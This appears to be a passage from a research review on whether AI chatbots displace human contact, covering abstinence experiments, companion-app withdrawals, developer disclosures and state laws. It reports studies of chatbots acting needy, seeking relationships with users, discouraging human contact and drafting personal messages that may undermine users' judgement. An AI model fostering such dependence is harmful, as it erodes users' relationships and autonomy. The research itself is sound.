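Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had done so for at least a month, and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

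The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers also asked people whether they had broken the rules. Participants answered five surveys and eleven short daily questionnaires about their mood, work and social contact, then a follow-up survey two weeks later.

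The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after it ended | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
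| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | Narrowly not |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

There was no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological well-being.

The evidence is stronger for how many people the participants saw than for how much time they spent with them. The average difference in socialising time could be due to chance, but the gap between the groups widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about 0.3 over the fortnight. The gap in the number of daily interactions widened too. This widening would make sense if people needed a few days to go back to asking others for things. Brief enthusiasm for the experiment would have made the gaps narrow over time.

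These results are too imprecise to give a useful displacement ratio. If daily socialising has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about 8 minutes a day, with a margin of error from roughly −1 to 16 minutes. Those 8 minutes would mean a ratio of 0.13 for someone who gave up an hour of AI use a day, but 0.53 for someone who gave up 15 minutes.

If assistants free up time for friends, people should have worked longer without them. There was no sign of this, but if daily working time has a standard deviation of three hours, the experiment could have missed an increase of up to about 20 minutes a day. People may also have worked the same hours and finished less.

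Loneliness was still lower two weeks after the experiment, but the estimate is too uncertain (about −0.30 to −0.03) to show that the benefit had grown. It is also unclear how far people had returned to their old AI habits. The two-week group reported using AI much less than the control group at that point (−0.43), but the ChatGPT records that 326 people chose to share showed no significant difference. Either the two-week group underestimated their use, or the records were too few and too variable to show a real reduction.

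### Losing a reason to ask

Zhao and colleagues think that people may have gone back to asking one another for help, which would explain why giving up ChatGPT could make them less lonely even if they mostly used it for practical tasks. In answers to a final open question, some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI.

A chatbot can displace contact by removing the reason for it, even if using the chatbot takes little time. Suppose Tom asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet and gets an answer in one minute. Otherwise, he would have gone to Leila's desk and talked with her for two minutes about the spreadsheet and six about her holiday. One minute of AI use has displaced eight minutes of contact, a ratio of 8. Television could hardly have had a ratio above 1, because it displaced company mainly by taking up the evening.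 The chatbot's quick answer leaves Tom with more free time, but both he and Leila miss a conversation.

A time diary could miss the cause of such a loss. It would show eight fewer minutes at Leila's desk and one minute with a chatbot. A researcher looking for what filled the missing time would probably attribute the loss to whatever Tom did in the other seven minutes.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Only 7.7% of the open answers, from about 20 people, described turning to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Seeking more interaction in general came up in 18.8% of answers, and having more free time or fewer distractions in 9.2%. Overall, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed ones. These answers all came from the two-week group, and some people who had given up AI for a day might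 also have said their social lives had improved.

The differences in who benefited may be stronger evidence. When people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the fall did not depend on how many minutes a day they normally used AI. If account age is measured in standard deviations, the estimates imply that loneliness fell by about 0.2 for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and by almost nothing if it was one standard deviation newer.

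If AI mainly took up time, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. If it mainly changed whom people turn to, how long they had used it could matter more than how heavily. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may no longer think of asking a colleague about spreadsheets, even if each question to ChatGPT takes only a minute.

The result may have more mundane explanations. Participants estimated their own daily minutes of use, and errors in such estimates can hide a real pattern, as they can with social media. Their memory of when they opened an account was probably more accurate. People who joined ChatGPT early may also differ from later users in age, job or sociability, and the researchers could not randomise when people joined. A new experiment could test the idea by asking people each day whom they went to for help, and by counting their requests to AI as well as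 their minutes of use.

### Could the effect be an artefact?

About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. The researchers had given the control group a short break partly to prevent this kind of difference. The difference may have remained because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn only $5.71.

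Unequal dropout could create a false benefit if the people who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues used a method that keeps the answers people gave before leaving. As a check, they gave more weight to people who finished the study and resembled those who left, and the estimates were similar. Both methods can fail if people left for reasons their earlier answers did not reflect, such as a new relationship.

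David Lee's method, which Fréget and colleagues cite for the French experiment, is a harsher test. Here it would mean removing first the loneliest 14% of the two-week group's finishers, then the least lonely 14% instead. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations, so the effect could lie between −0.35 and +0.15. Those limits are worst cases, in which all of the extra finishers came from one end of the loneliness scale. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would narrow the range, though probably not enough to rule out zero.

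The effect is also small for an experiment of this size. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.3. With the 500 people who finished, a simple comparison of final scores would have had about a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10. Using several surveys from each person roughly doubled the precision, but the margin of error still runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. Estimates that barely pass a significance test tend to be too large, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.10.

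If the longer break had no effect, a difference in loneliness this large would appear about 2.8% of the time. The researchers did not adjust this figure for multiple tests because they had made a separate prediction about loneliness in advance. But they had made another about mood, and a simple correction for two tests would raise the figure to 5.6%, just over the usual 5% threshold.

The team had registered a plan to compare the groups' final scores, adjusting for their first answers. Their main analysis instead combined all the surveys in one model and adjusted for demographic characteristics. They report that a weighted comparison of final scores, which is closer to the plan, gave estimates of similar size and direction, and that leaving out the demographic characteristics made little difference. The choice of model therefore probably did not create the effect, but it may have determined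 whether the effect passed the significance threshold, since a similar estimate with a wider margin of error would not pass.

Participants knew they were abstaining, and all the social outcomes were self-reported. The control group's one-day break made the purpose of the study harder to guess, but people who went without AI for two weeks had much more reason to expect a change. If they had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though, they would probably have reported better moods too. The $80 bonus is an unlikely explanation for the same reason.

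Some people in the two-week group also used AI when they should not have, though 81% of those who finished complied fully. Because the comparison is intention-to-treat, this probably makes the effect of a complete break look slightly too small. If the people who broke the rules got no benefit, the effect on the rest would be about −0.12.

The researchers do not know what would have happened to people who refused to stop using AI. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users they screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who cannot do their jobs without an assistant, or who talk to one every night, would probably have asked for more money. They might have had the most human contact to regain, or nobody to turn to.

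Despite these weaknesses, the result points the same way as the French adoption experiment, in which people assigned to have personal conversations with AI spent less time with friends and family. In the French experiment, the AI group had the more demanding task, while in the American one the more demanding task was to avoid AI. If demanding tasks make people report worse social lives, that could explain the French result but not the American one.

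### When companies change or remove an AI

Product changes can affect far more people than an experiment, including those who would never agree to stop using AI. To learn how such a change affects human contact, researchers need to know that it reduced AI use, find similar people who kept their access, and measure both groups' contact before and after. The best-known cases don't meet all of these requirements, partly because users could usually switch to something else.

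| Change | What users could turn to | What researchers studied |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removed erotic role-play, February 2023 | The rest of the app | Emotions and mental health terms in Reddit posts |
| OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, August 2025, and later retired it | Newer ChatGPT models | Emotions and attachment in online posts |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Other apps, or an account with a false age | Teenagers' accounts of restrictions on companion apps |
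| Chinese companies withdrew companions, 2026 | Other services, or a rebuilt companion | Discussions on the social network RedNote |

Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about the app. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 out of 3,072 before the change (0.13%) to 63 out of 9,721 afterwards (0.65%). Negative posts also became more common, with no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022.

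But the number of posts per day rose from 93 to 374, so many of the later posts may have come from people who had seldom written before. Suppose 10 contented users post every day, and 30 unhappy users who normally only read the forum start posting after the change. The share of unhappy posts would rise from zero to 75% even if nobody's mood had changed. Tracking the same users before and after the change would partly solve this problem. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts cannot establish causation.

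In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their app. Those who imagined their companion turning cold expected to mourn it much more than those who imagined no change (51 versus 8 on a 100-point scale). Having the option to restore the old version reduced expected mourning from 51 to 39. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence about how people expect to feel.

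A later analysis by De Freitas's team covered 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% around the Replika change, and from 20% to 33% when OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. De Freitas said the people posting were probably heavier users than most and might have had fewer friends offline.

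OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option, then retired it in February 2026. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep it. About 27% showed signs of attachment, such as giving the model a name, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes the switch to GPT-5 as a natural experiment, but it covers only the first 48 hours of reactions, which is far too short to see whether anyone's social habits changed. Users could also keep talking to GPT-5, so measuring their social lives would have shown the effect of a different model, not of having no AI.

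Several companies in China withdrew user-created AI companions around the time national rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026. For *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies about the withdrawals. Some users moved to another service or tried to rebuild the same companion there, while others invested less in such relationships or stopped altogether. A comparison that assumed everyone had lost their companion would therefore understate the effect of losing one.

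### A better experiment hidden in an age limit

Character.AI's ban is the most promising of these changes for measuring contact, because it applied only to users under 18. From 25 November 2025, they could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers can therefore compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who are otherwise fairly similar.

People's social lives also change around 18 for other reasons, such as leaving school, so researchers would need to compare the gap between 17- and 18-year-olds before and after the ban. Suppose 17-year-old users spent 10 more minutes a day with friends than 18-year-old users before the ban, and 16 more afterwards. If the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, the ban added 6 minutes a day.

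Many 17-year-olds may not have lost access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the app's age checks as weak and notes that users can easily sign up with a false age. If only half of the 17-year-olds lost access, an average gain of 6 minutes across the whole group would mean a gain of 12 minutes for each person who did. To make that correction, researchers would need to know how many had kept using the app or moved to another one.

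The available evidence on teenagers is about the support they lose when chatbots are restricted, not whether they then spend more time with friends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied teenagers who felt they relied too much on companion chatbots. Some accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative play as well. Those who had used a chatbot to cope with difficulties felt that the restrictions took that help away, and they asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, which is a reason to phase in a ban.

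### Grief is not a measure of contact

Most research on these changes has measured distress. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companion had changed or disappeared. The main reactions were separation distress, grief, depressive symptoms and a feeling of isolation. Some users avoided all chatbots afterwards, and others tried to recreate the companion elsewhere.

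People who grieve for an AI companion were attached to it, but they may not have given up any human company for it. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine various losses, and the users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet. Mourning a pet doesn't show that it replaced human company either, since a dog's owner may have made many of their friends while walking it.

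Their survey of 101 Replika users bears more directly on displacement. On average, they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close to it than to a close relative. Replika might have weakened their friendships, or people with weak friendships might have been more likely to choose it. The users also felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands. This led De Freitas and colleagues to suggest that the users were more reclusive than average, which gives the second explanation some support.

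Grief can also distort a study that does measure contact. Suppose an AI companion has been displacing 10 minutes a day of a user's time with friends, and when she loses it, grief keeps her at home for three weeks. A survey in the second week would show that her contact had fallen, which might wrongly suggest that the companion had been helping her to see people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies the term "disenfranchised grief" to losses that other people dismiss or mock, and someone who expects mockery may hide her loss and avoid her friends for a while. Researchers would need to keep measuring contact for several months to separate this reaction from any lasting change.

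Researchers may soon have another opportunity to study what happens when people lose access to a chatbot. In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection while it looked for a buyer. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if nobody made an offer that kept it running. A closure would affect adults as well as teenagers, and users could not avoid it by lying about their age. To learn from it, researchers would have to start recording users' time with other people and their use of all AI services while the platform is still open. They would also have to record the same things for users of a similar app that is not closing.

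## What developers disclose and what laws require

In August 2024, OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's risks, that people might form relationships with the model, "reducing their need for human interaction". It added that this might help lonely people but could also affect healthy relationships. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on companion chatbots, quotes the warning. Since the warning, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several figures on emotional and personal use. Their logs record what people type or say to a chatbot, but not how much time those people spend with anyone else.

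### Emotional cues in ChatGPT logs

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. A language model answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted companionship or preferred the chatbot to people for talking about emotions. It first answered five broad questions, on topics such as loneliness and dependence. It then answered each of 20 narrower questions only if the answer to a related broad question was yes.

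The researchers compared two groups who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for spoken conversation. "Power users" ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, while the control group was a random sample of its users. Power users showed more emotional cues on every measure. But among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority rarely or never showed most of the cues. A small number showed them in over half of their conversations, and an average across all users would hide them.

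Neither group included people who only typed, so the results do not represent ChatGPT users in general. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

Over three months, power users' emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, though they increased for some people. Regression to the mean could explain part of the decline. People entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, and if that day was also unusually emotional, their later conversations would tend to show fewer cues.

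A survey of 4,076 users in the two groups came closer to measuring displacement by asking whether using ChatGPT had decreased or increased their desire to interact with other people. To answer, users had to guess how sociable they would have felt without ChatGPT. A person can also want more company without getting it. Users chose whether to respond, and the survey appeared only on the website, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

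### How many people is 0.15%?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users and 0.03% of messages show signs of possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's concern includes exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is close to displacement, but OpenAI has to infer it from what people write, so it may not count someone who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions it.

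OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The percentage therefore converts to:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The total over a year could range from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million (52 × 1.2 million), if they are different people every week. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

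Small errors in detection can also change the estimate a lot. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find most rare cases will also flag some people wrongly. The table shows two hypothetical sets of results for a million users.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are heavily attached | 1,000 | 500 |
| Of these, correctly flagged (80%) | 800 | 400 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 699 (0.07%) | 1,099 (0.11%) |
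| Total flagged | 1,499 | 1,499 |

Both examples would produce a published figure of 0.15%, although the first has twice as many heavily attached people as the second. OpenAI did not publish error rates with its estimate, so readers cannot tell how much to correct it. OpenAI also cautions that later estimates may not be comparable as its methods change.

Even with perfect detection, the percentage could fall without anyone becoming less attached. If 100 million people joined ChatGPT just for help with spreadsheets, the same 1.2 million would make up 0.13% of users instead of 0.15%.

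### Counting conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) counted conversations instead of users. Of 4,459,238 conversations from 13 days in April 2025, 131,484 (2.9%) were "affective", meaning people came with an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, coaching or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

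A Claude model sorted the conversations, after removing those mainly about producing content, such as stories or business documents. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a check in which three people labelled 100 conversations and agreed with the model on the type of affective conversation 84.3% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well the model detects companionship, because a random 100 conversations would contain fewer than one example on average. The check also used conversations that people had chosen to share with Anthropic, for instance by sending feedback, which may be unusual.

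Percentages of conversations can understate how much time a person spends on companionship. Suppose Omar has ten two-minute conversations with Claude about computer code, then talks to it for three hours because he is lonely. Companionship accounts for one of his 11 conversations (9%) but 180 of his 200 minutes (90%). Anthropic also did not analyse individual users over time, so it could not tell whether anyone was becoming more dependent.

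The study covered adults using Anthropic's Free and Pro services. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, which made up less than 0.1% of conversations. Anthropic notes that apps built for companionship may show very different patterns.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations sought personal guidance. This category includes questions about money, health and law, and the researchers filtered their sample for unique users, which limits the influence of heavy users, so the figure does not show that emotional use had doubled since 2025. Only 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, were about relationships.

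In the same study, 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned using other sources of support, including family, friends, professionals and digital sources. The share who had talked to another person could be lower, since some had only consulted digital sources, or higher, since others may have asked a friend without telling Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked if they had not asked Claude. It suggests interviewing people afterwards, which could show what they did next, but they would still have to guess what they would have done without Claude.

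Chatbots can also affect relationships by shaping what people say to each other. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might be undermining people's judgement or control over their lives. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this, but the rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some cases, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. A couple who exchange such messages may be in touch as often as before, so measuring only how often they are in touch would miss any loss of quality.

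| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users showing possible heightened attachment | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages showing possible heightened attachment | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Affective conversations | 4.5 million conversations | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companionship and roleplay | 4.5 million conversations | Under 0.5% |
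| Anthropic, 2026 | Conversations seeking personal guidance | 639,000 conversations | About 6% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential for disempowerment | 1.5 million conversations | Under 0.1% |

These shares can't be used to rank the two companies' products, because the companies counted different things. The shares also leave out most practical use, which is mainly what people gave up in Zhao and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment. A product could therefore still displace human contact even if its company eliminated users' emotional attachment to it.

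### Tests of what a chatbot replies

Companies also test how their models respond to people who seem too attached. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them" and asks what makes talking to it easier.

An automated grader judged that OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with one another on what a good response was 71% to 77% of the time.

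OpenAI has since made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the test as checking whether a model follows the company's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. *GPT-Live*, its report on newer voice models, gives scores of 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode and 0.91 for GPT-Live-1. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, the failure rate fell from 28% to 9%. But OpenAI used artificial prompts chosen to provoke failures, so the 9% does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

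Outsiders can run some tests of this kind because Phang and colleagues published the questions they used to classify conversations. Several cover the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it acts needy or says it wants the user to keep talking. Anthropic published a question about whether Claude directs people elsewhere, but its examples are professionals, support groups and other authoritative sources, so a suggestion to phone a friend might not count.

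A good reply does not guarantee a good outcome. Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of a chatbot's personality on social health, and Ibrahim and colleagues detected none on social time. Suppose one chatbot suggests contacting a friend in 90 of every 100 conversations, and users follow one suggestion in 30, which leads to 3 contacts. Another makes the suggestion in only 30 conversations, but at better moments, and users follow one in five. The second chatbot leads to 6 contacts, although it would score lower on a test that counted suggestions. Users who find the first chatbot's advice irritating might also switch to an app that never mentions their friends.

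### Duties to warn, interrupt, refer and report

California and New York both passed laws on AI companions in 2025. California's applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so the law may cover general-purpose assistants that people also use for company. The table summarises the main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and *Section 1702* (2025).

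| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Tell users that the chatbot is not human if they could reasonably think it is, and always tell known minors | Tell all users at the start of an interaction, at most once a day |
| Interrupt | Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
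| Refer | Direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services |
| Report | Publish the suicide-prevention protocol and, from July 2027, send the state an annual report | No section on reporting in the bill as introduced in the Assembly |

The reminders are a weak safeguard against displacement. Three hours is about five times the 35 minutes a day that Americans spend on socialising as their main activity, so a chatbot could replace all of that time without triggering a reminder.

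California requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If a company's referrals rose from 10,000 to 20,000, it could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had become better at detecting distress, or that it had twice as many users. Companies do not have to report their number of users, which would help rule out the last explanation.

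Neither California's 2025 law nor the New York sections on warnings and crisis referrals requires companies to measure users' contact with other people. California's law also limits the annual report to the items it lists, so companies that wanted to disclose data on that contact would have to publish it separately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law dropped both requirements.

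State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In September, California enacted further child-protection laws that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Session limits could reduce AI use more than reminders do, but children might spend the time on video games instead of with friends.

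New York followed in October with a law banning 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, such as pretending to be human. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to check users' ages by several methods. Stronger age checks could make it easier to study what happens when teenagers lose access to a companion, since fewer could get round the rules than under Character.AI's ban. But companies must delete the age data after checking it, so researchers would have to ask users their ages directly.

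## The figures developers could report, and the study behind them

Developers could publish more informative figures than the law requires. Some of these figures require only the logs that companies already keep. Measuring how many minutes users spend with friends and family would require users who agree to keep diaries and let researchers link the diaries to the logs. A company would also have to change its product for a randomly chosen group of users to learn whether the chatbot caused any change in those minutes.

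### Figures from logs alone

Developers can use their logs to measure how much time people spend using a chatbot socially (for company, comfort or personal advice) and how that time changes as accounts get older. Account age matters because loneliness fell more among people with older accounts when Zhao and colleagues had participants give up AI. An average would hide a small number of very heavy users, so developers should publish the whole distribution.

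They should also follow everyone who joined in the same month, including people who later leave:

heavy social use in month *m* = people with over an hour a day of social use in month *m* ÷ everyone who joined at the start

The table follows 1,000 invented people, none of whom changes how much they use the chatbot until they quit.

| | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Light users still active (5 minutes a day) | 900 | 300 |
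| Heavy users still active (70 minutes a day) | 100 | 90 |
| Average minutes among active users | 11.5 | 20 |
| Heavy users as a share of active users | 10% | 23% |
| Heavy users as a share of everyone who joined | 10% | 9% |

The average among active users rises from 11.5 to 20 minutes only because light users leave. Something similar probably happens on real apps. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later (odds ratio 1.95).

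A company could make heavy use look rare by setting the threshold at three hours instead of one. This would be harder if the company published minutes of use for the median user and for users at the 90th and 99th percentiles.

These figures cannot show what the minutes replaced, or whether someone who stopped using one chatbot moved to another. They also reveal little about how people feel. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much people liked a chatbot and how sad they were when conversations ended. Over four weeks, liking and sadness both rose for 45.2% of people, while 23.0% became sadder but liked the chatbot less, a difference that might not appear in a usage log.

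Logs can also show how often a chatbot's replies encourage or discourage contact with other people:

encouragement rate = relevant conversations in which a reply encourages contact with someone the user knows ÷ all relevant conversations

The discouragement rate is also a share of relevant conversations, those in which the user mentions a problem or decision that a friend, relative or colleague might help with. If developers counted every conversation, a surge in spreadsheet questions would lower both rates.

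Developers should report the rate at which a chatbot encourages contact separately from the rate at which it discourages it. Suppose one chatbot encourages contact in 20% of relevant conversations and never discourages it, while another encourages it in 25% and discourages it in 5%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives 20% for both chatbots, which hides the conversations where the second chatbot discouraged contact. Some of that advice may be good, for instance if the user is thinking of ringing a violent former partner, so people would have to judge a sample of the replies.

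Neither rate measures whether users follow the advice. The encouragement rate is also easy to inflate, because a company could add "you could also ask a friend" to every answer. The rate would reach 100%, but users would soon ignore the sentence. Outside researchers could make this harder by writing the scoring rules themselves, marking down irrelevant suggestions and changing the test conversations each year.

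Researchers can run some of these tests without any logs. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had another model score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year. A test like this can compare companies fairly, though the prompts may not resemble what lonely users write.

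Even automatic sorting of intimate conversations will bother some users. Developers can limit the intrusion by storing only the category and length of each conversation and publishing figures only for groups of at least, say, 1,000 people. They could also let users opt out, but would then have to report how many did, since those with the most private conversations may be the most likely to opt out.

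### Figures that need users' consent

To measure human contact, researchers have to ask people about it. The table defines four outcomes they could collect from users who agree to take part.

| Outcome | Definition | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with others | Average daily minutes in company or on a call, from a seven-day diary | Whether the time was enjoyable |
| People seen | Number of different people met in person during the diary week | How long the meetings lasted or how close the people were |
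| Requests to people | Number of times a week the user asked someone for help, advice or information | Whether the request led to a longer conversation |
| Loneliness | Average score on a validated scale, such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale | How much contact the user had |

A scale is validated if researchers have checked that it gives consistent answers and agrees with other signs of what it is meant to measure. Readers could compare results across companies if every company used the same scale instead of writing its own question.

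Few studies have counted requests for help, although these may be the first kind of contact that a general-purpose assistant displaces. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reporting a 28-day ChatGPT trial, asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people, before and after five daily conversations with AI about relationships, how comfortable they felt seeking advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert.

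After the five days, participants in the Tailored to you study were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of the humans. Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking humans. But all three groups talked to AI, so the change could have come from spending five days thinking about relationship problems. Someone who feels less comfortable asking a friend may still ask, so a daily count of requests to people and to AI would be closer to what researchers need to know.

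Reporting the number of requests to people, rather than their share of all requests, avoids mistaking additional chatbot use for a loss of human contact. Suppose Ines asks her colleagues three questions a day and starts asking a chatbot seven more that she would previously have left unanswered. The share of her questions that go to people falls from 100% to 30%, although she talks to her colleagues as much as before.

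People who agree to link their logs may differ from those who refuse. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 326 of the 442 people who answered the final follow-up (74%) shared their ChatGPT usage data. A developer could compare volunteers' average use with that of all eligible users, without giving researchers the records of non-volunteers. If volunteers used the chatbot socially for 5 minutes a day and everyone else for 15, readers would know the results might not apply to heavier users.

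Spending less time with others can also be a relief. A woman who looks after her father all day may want an hour to herself, and a man who used to ask a contemptuous brother for help with his taxes may be glad to stop. Researchers could ask whether people had more contact than they wanted, less, or about the right amount, and report the share who had too little.

That question cannot replace the count of minutes, because a chatbot may change how much company people want. Someone who slowly stops seeing friends might say after a year that she has all the contact she needs. Whether she has lost anything is partly a question of values, so a report should give both figures and let readers see when the two conflict.

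### One study from start to finish

Suppose a company has built a memory feature that lets its companion app recall earlier conversations. Before launching the feature, the company asks an outside research team to test in a randomised trial whether it affects how much time users spend with other people.

Kirk and colleagues have already randomised memory in a four-week experiment. People noticed the feature, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without it, but it had no detectable effect on their social health. Akbulut and colleagues found that memory did not make people feel closer to the chatbot over five days. The results might differ after a year, because a companion has much more to remember by then.

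The study would run as follows:

1. The researchers invite people who have just opened an account. Those who agree keep a seven-day diary and answer questions about loneliness, social support and their use of other AI services.
2. A computer randomly gives half of them the memory feature. The others use the same app without it for 12 months.
3. Both groups keep another seven-day diary after 3 months and again after 12. The app records their minutes of use throughout.
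4. The researchers calculate the intention-to-treat effect on each outcome.
5. They recruit a new group of beginners each year and repeat the study.

The two follow-ups can show whether a loss of contact lasts or fades. If people with the feature have 6 fewer minutes of contact a day than the control group at 3 months but no fewer at 12, they may have adapted. Or the control group may have found another app with a memory, so researchers need to keep asking participants about other services they use.

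Repeating the study each year separates the effects of experience from those of newer models, which HomeNet could not do.

The researchers should say in the invitation that they are studying daily life, without mentioning displacement. Gershuny thought that diary keepers would have no reason to mislead researchers if the explanation of the study did not point to a particular topic. The researchers can explain the full purpose at the end. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who dropped out, which group they had been in and let them ask for their data to be deleted.

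Withholding a new feature is easier to justify than removing one people already have. The control group would keep the app it signed up for and could get the feature after 12 months. Taking memory away from established users could cause the kind of grief that followed Replika's changes, and that grief would also distort the results.

Adding a feature can also do harm, and a warmer persona may be riskier than a memory feature. For every 23 people Kirk and colleagues assigned to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more became sadder at parting while enjoying the chatbot less. The figure was one in 11 when people with the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. A trial of personas could therefore compare the company's current persona with a less relationship-seeking one, so that nobody gets a riskier product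 than they would have had outside the trial. An independent committee should be able to stop any trial early.

A small pilot can catch some problems before the main study. Akbulut and colleagues tested their system on 119 people for two days, noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional than the user had, and changed its instructions.

### How many people the study needs

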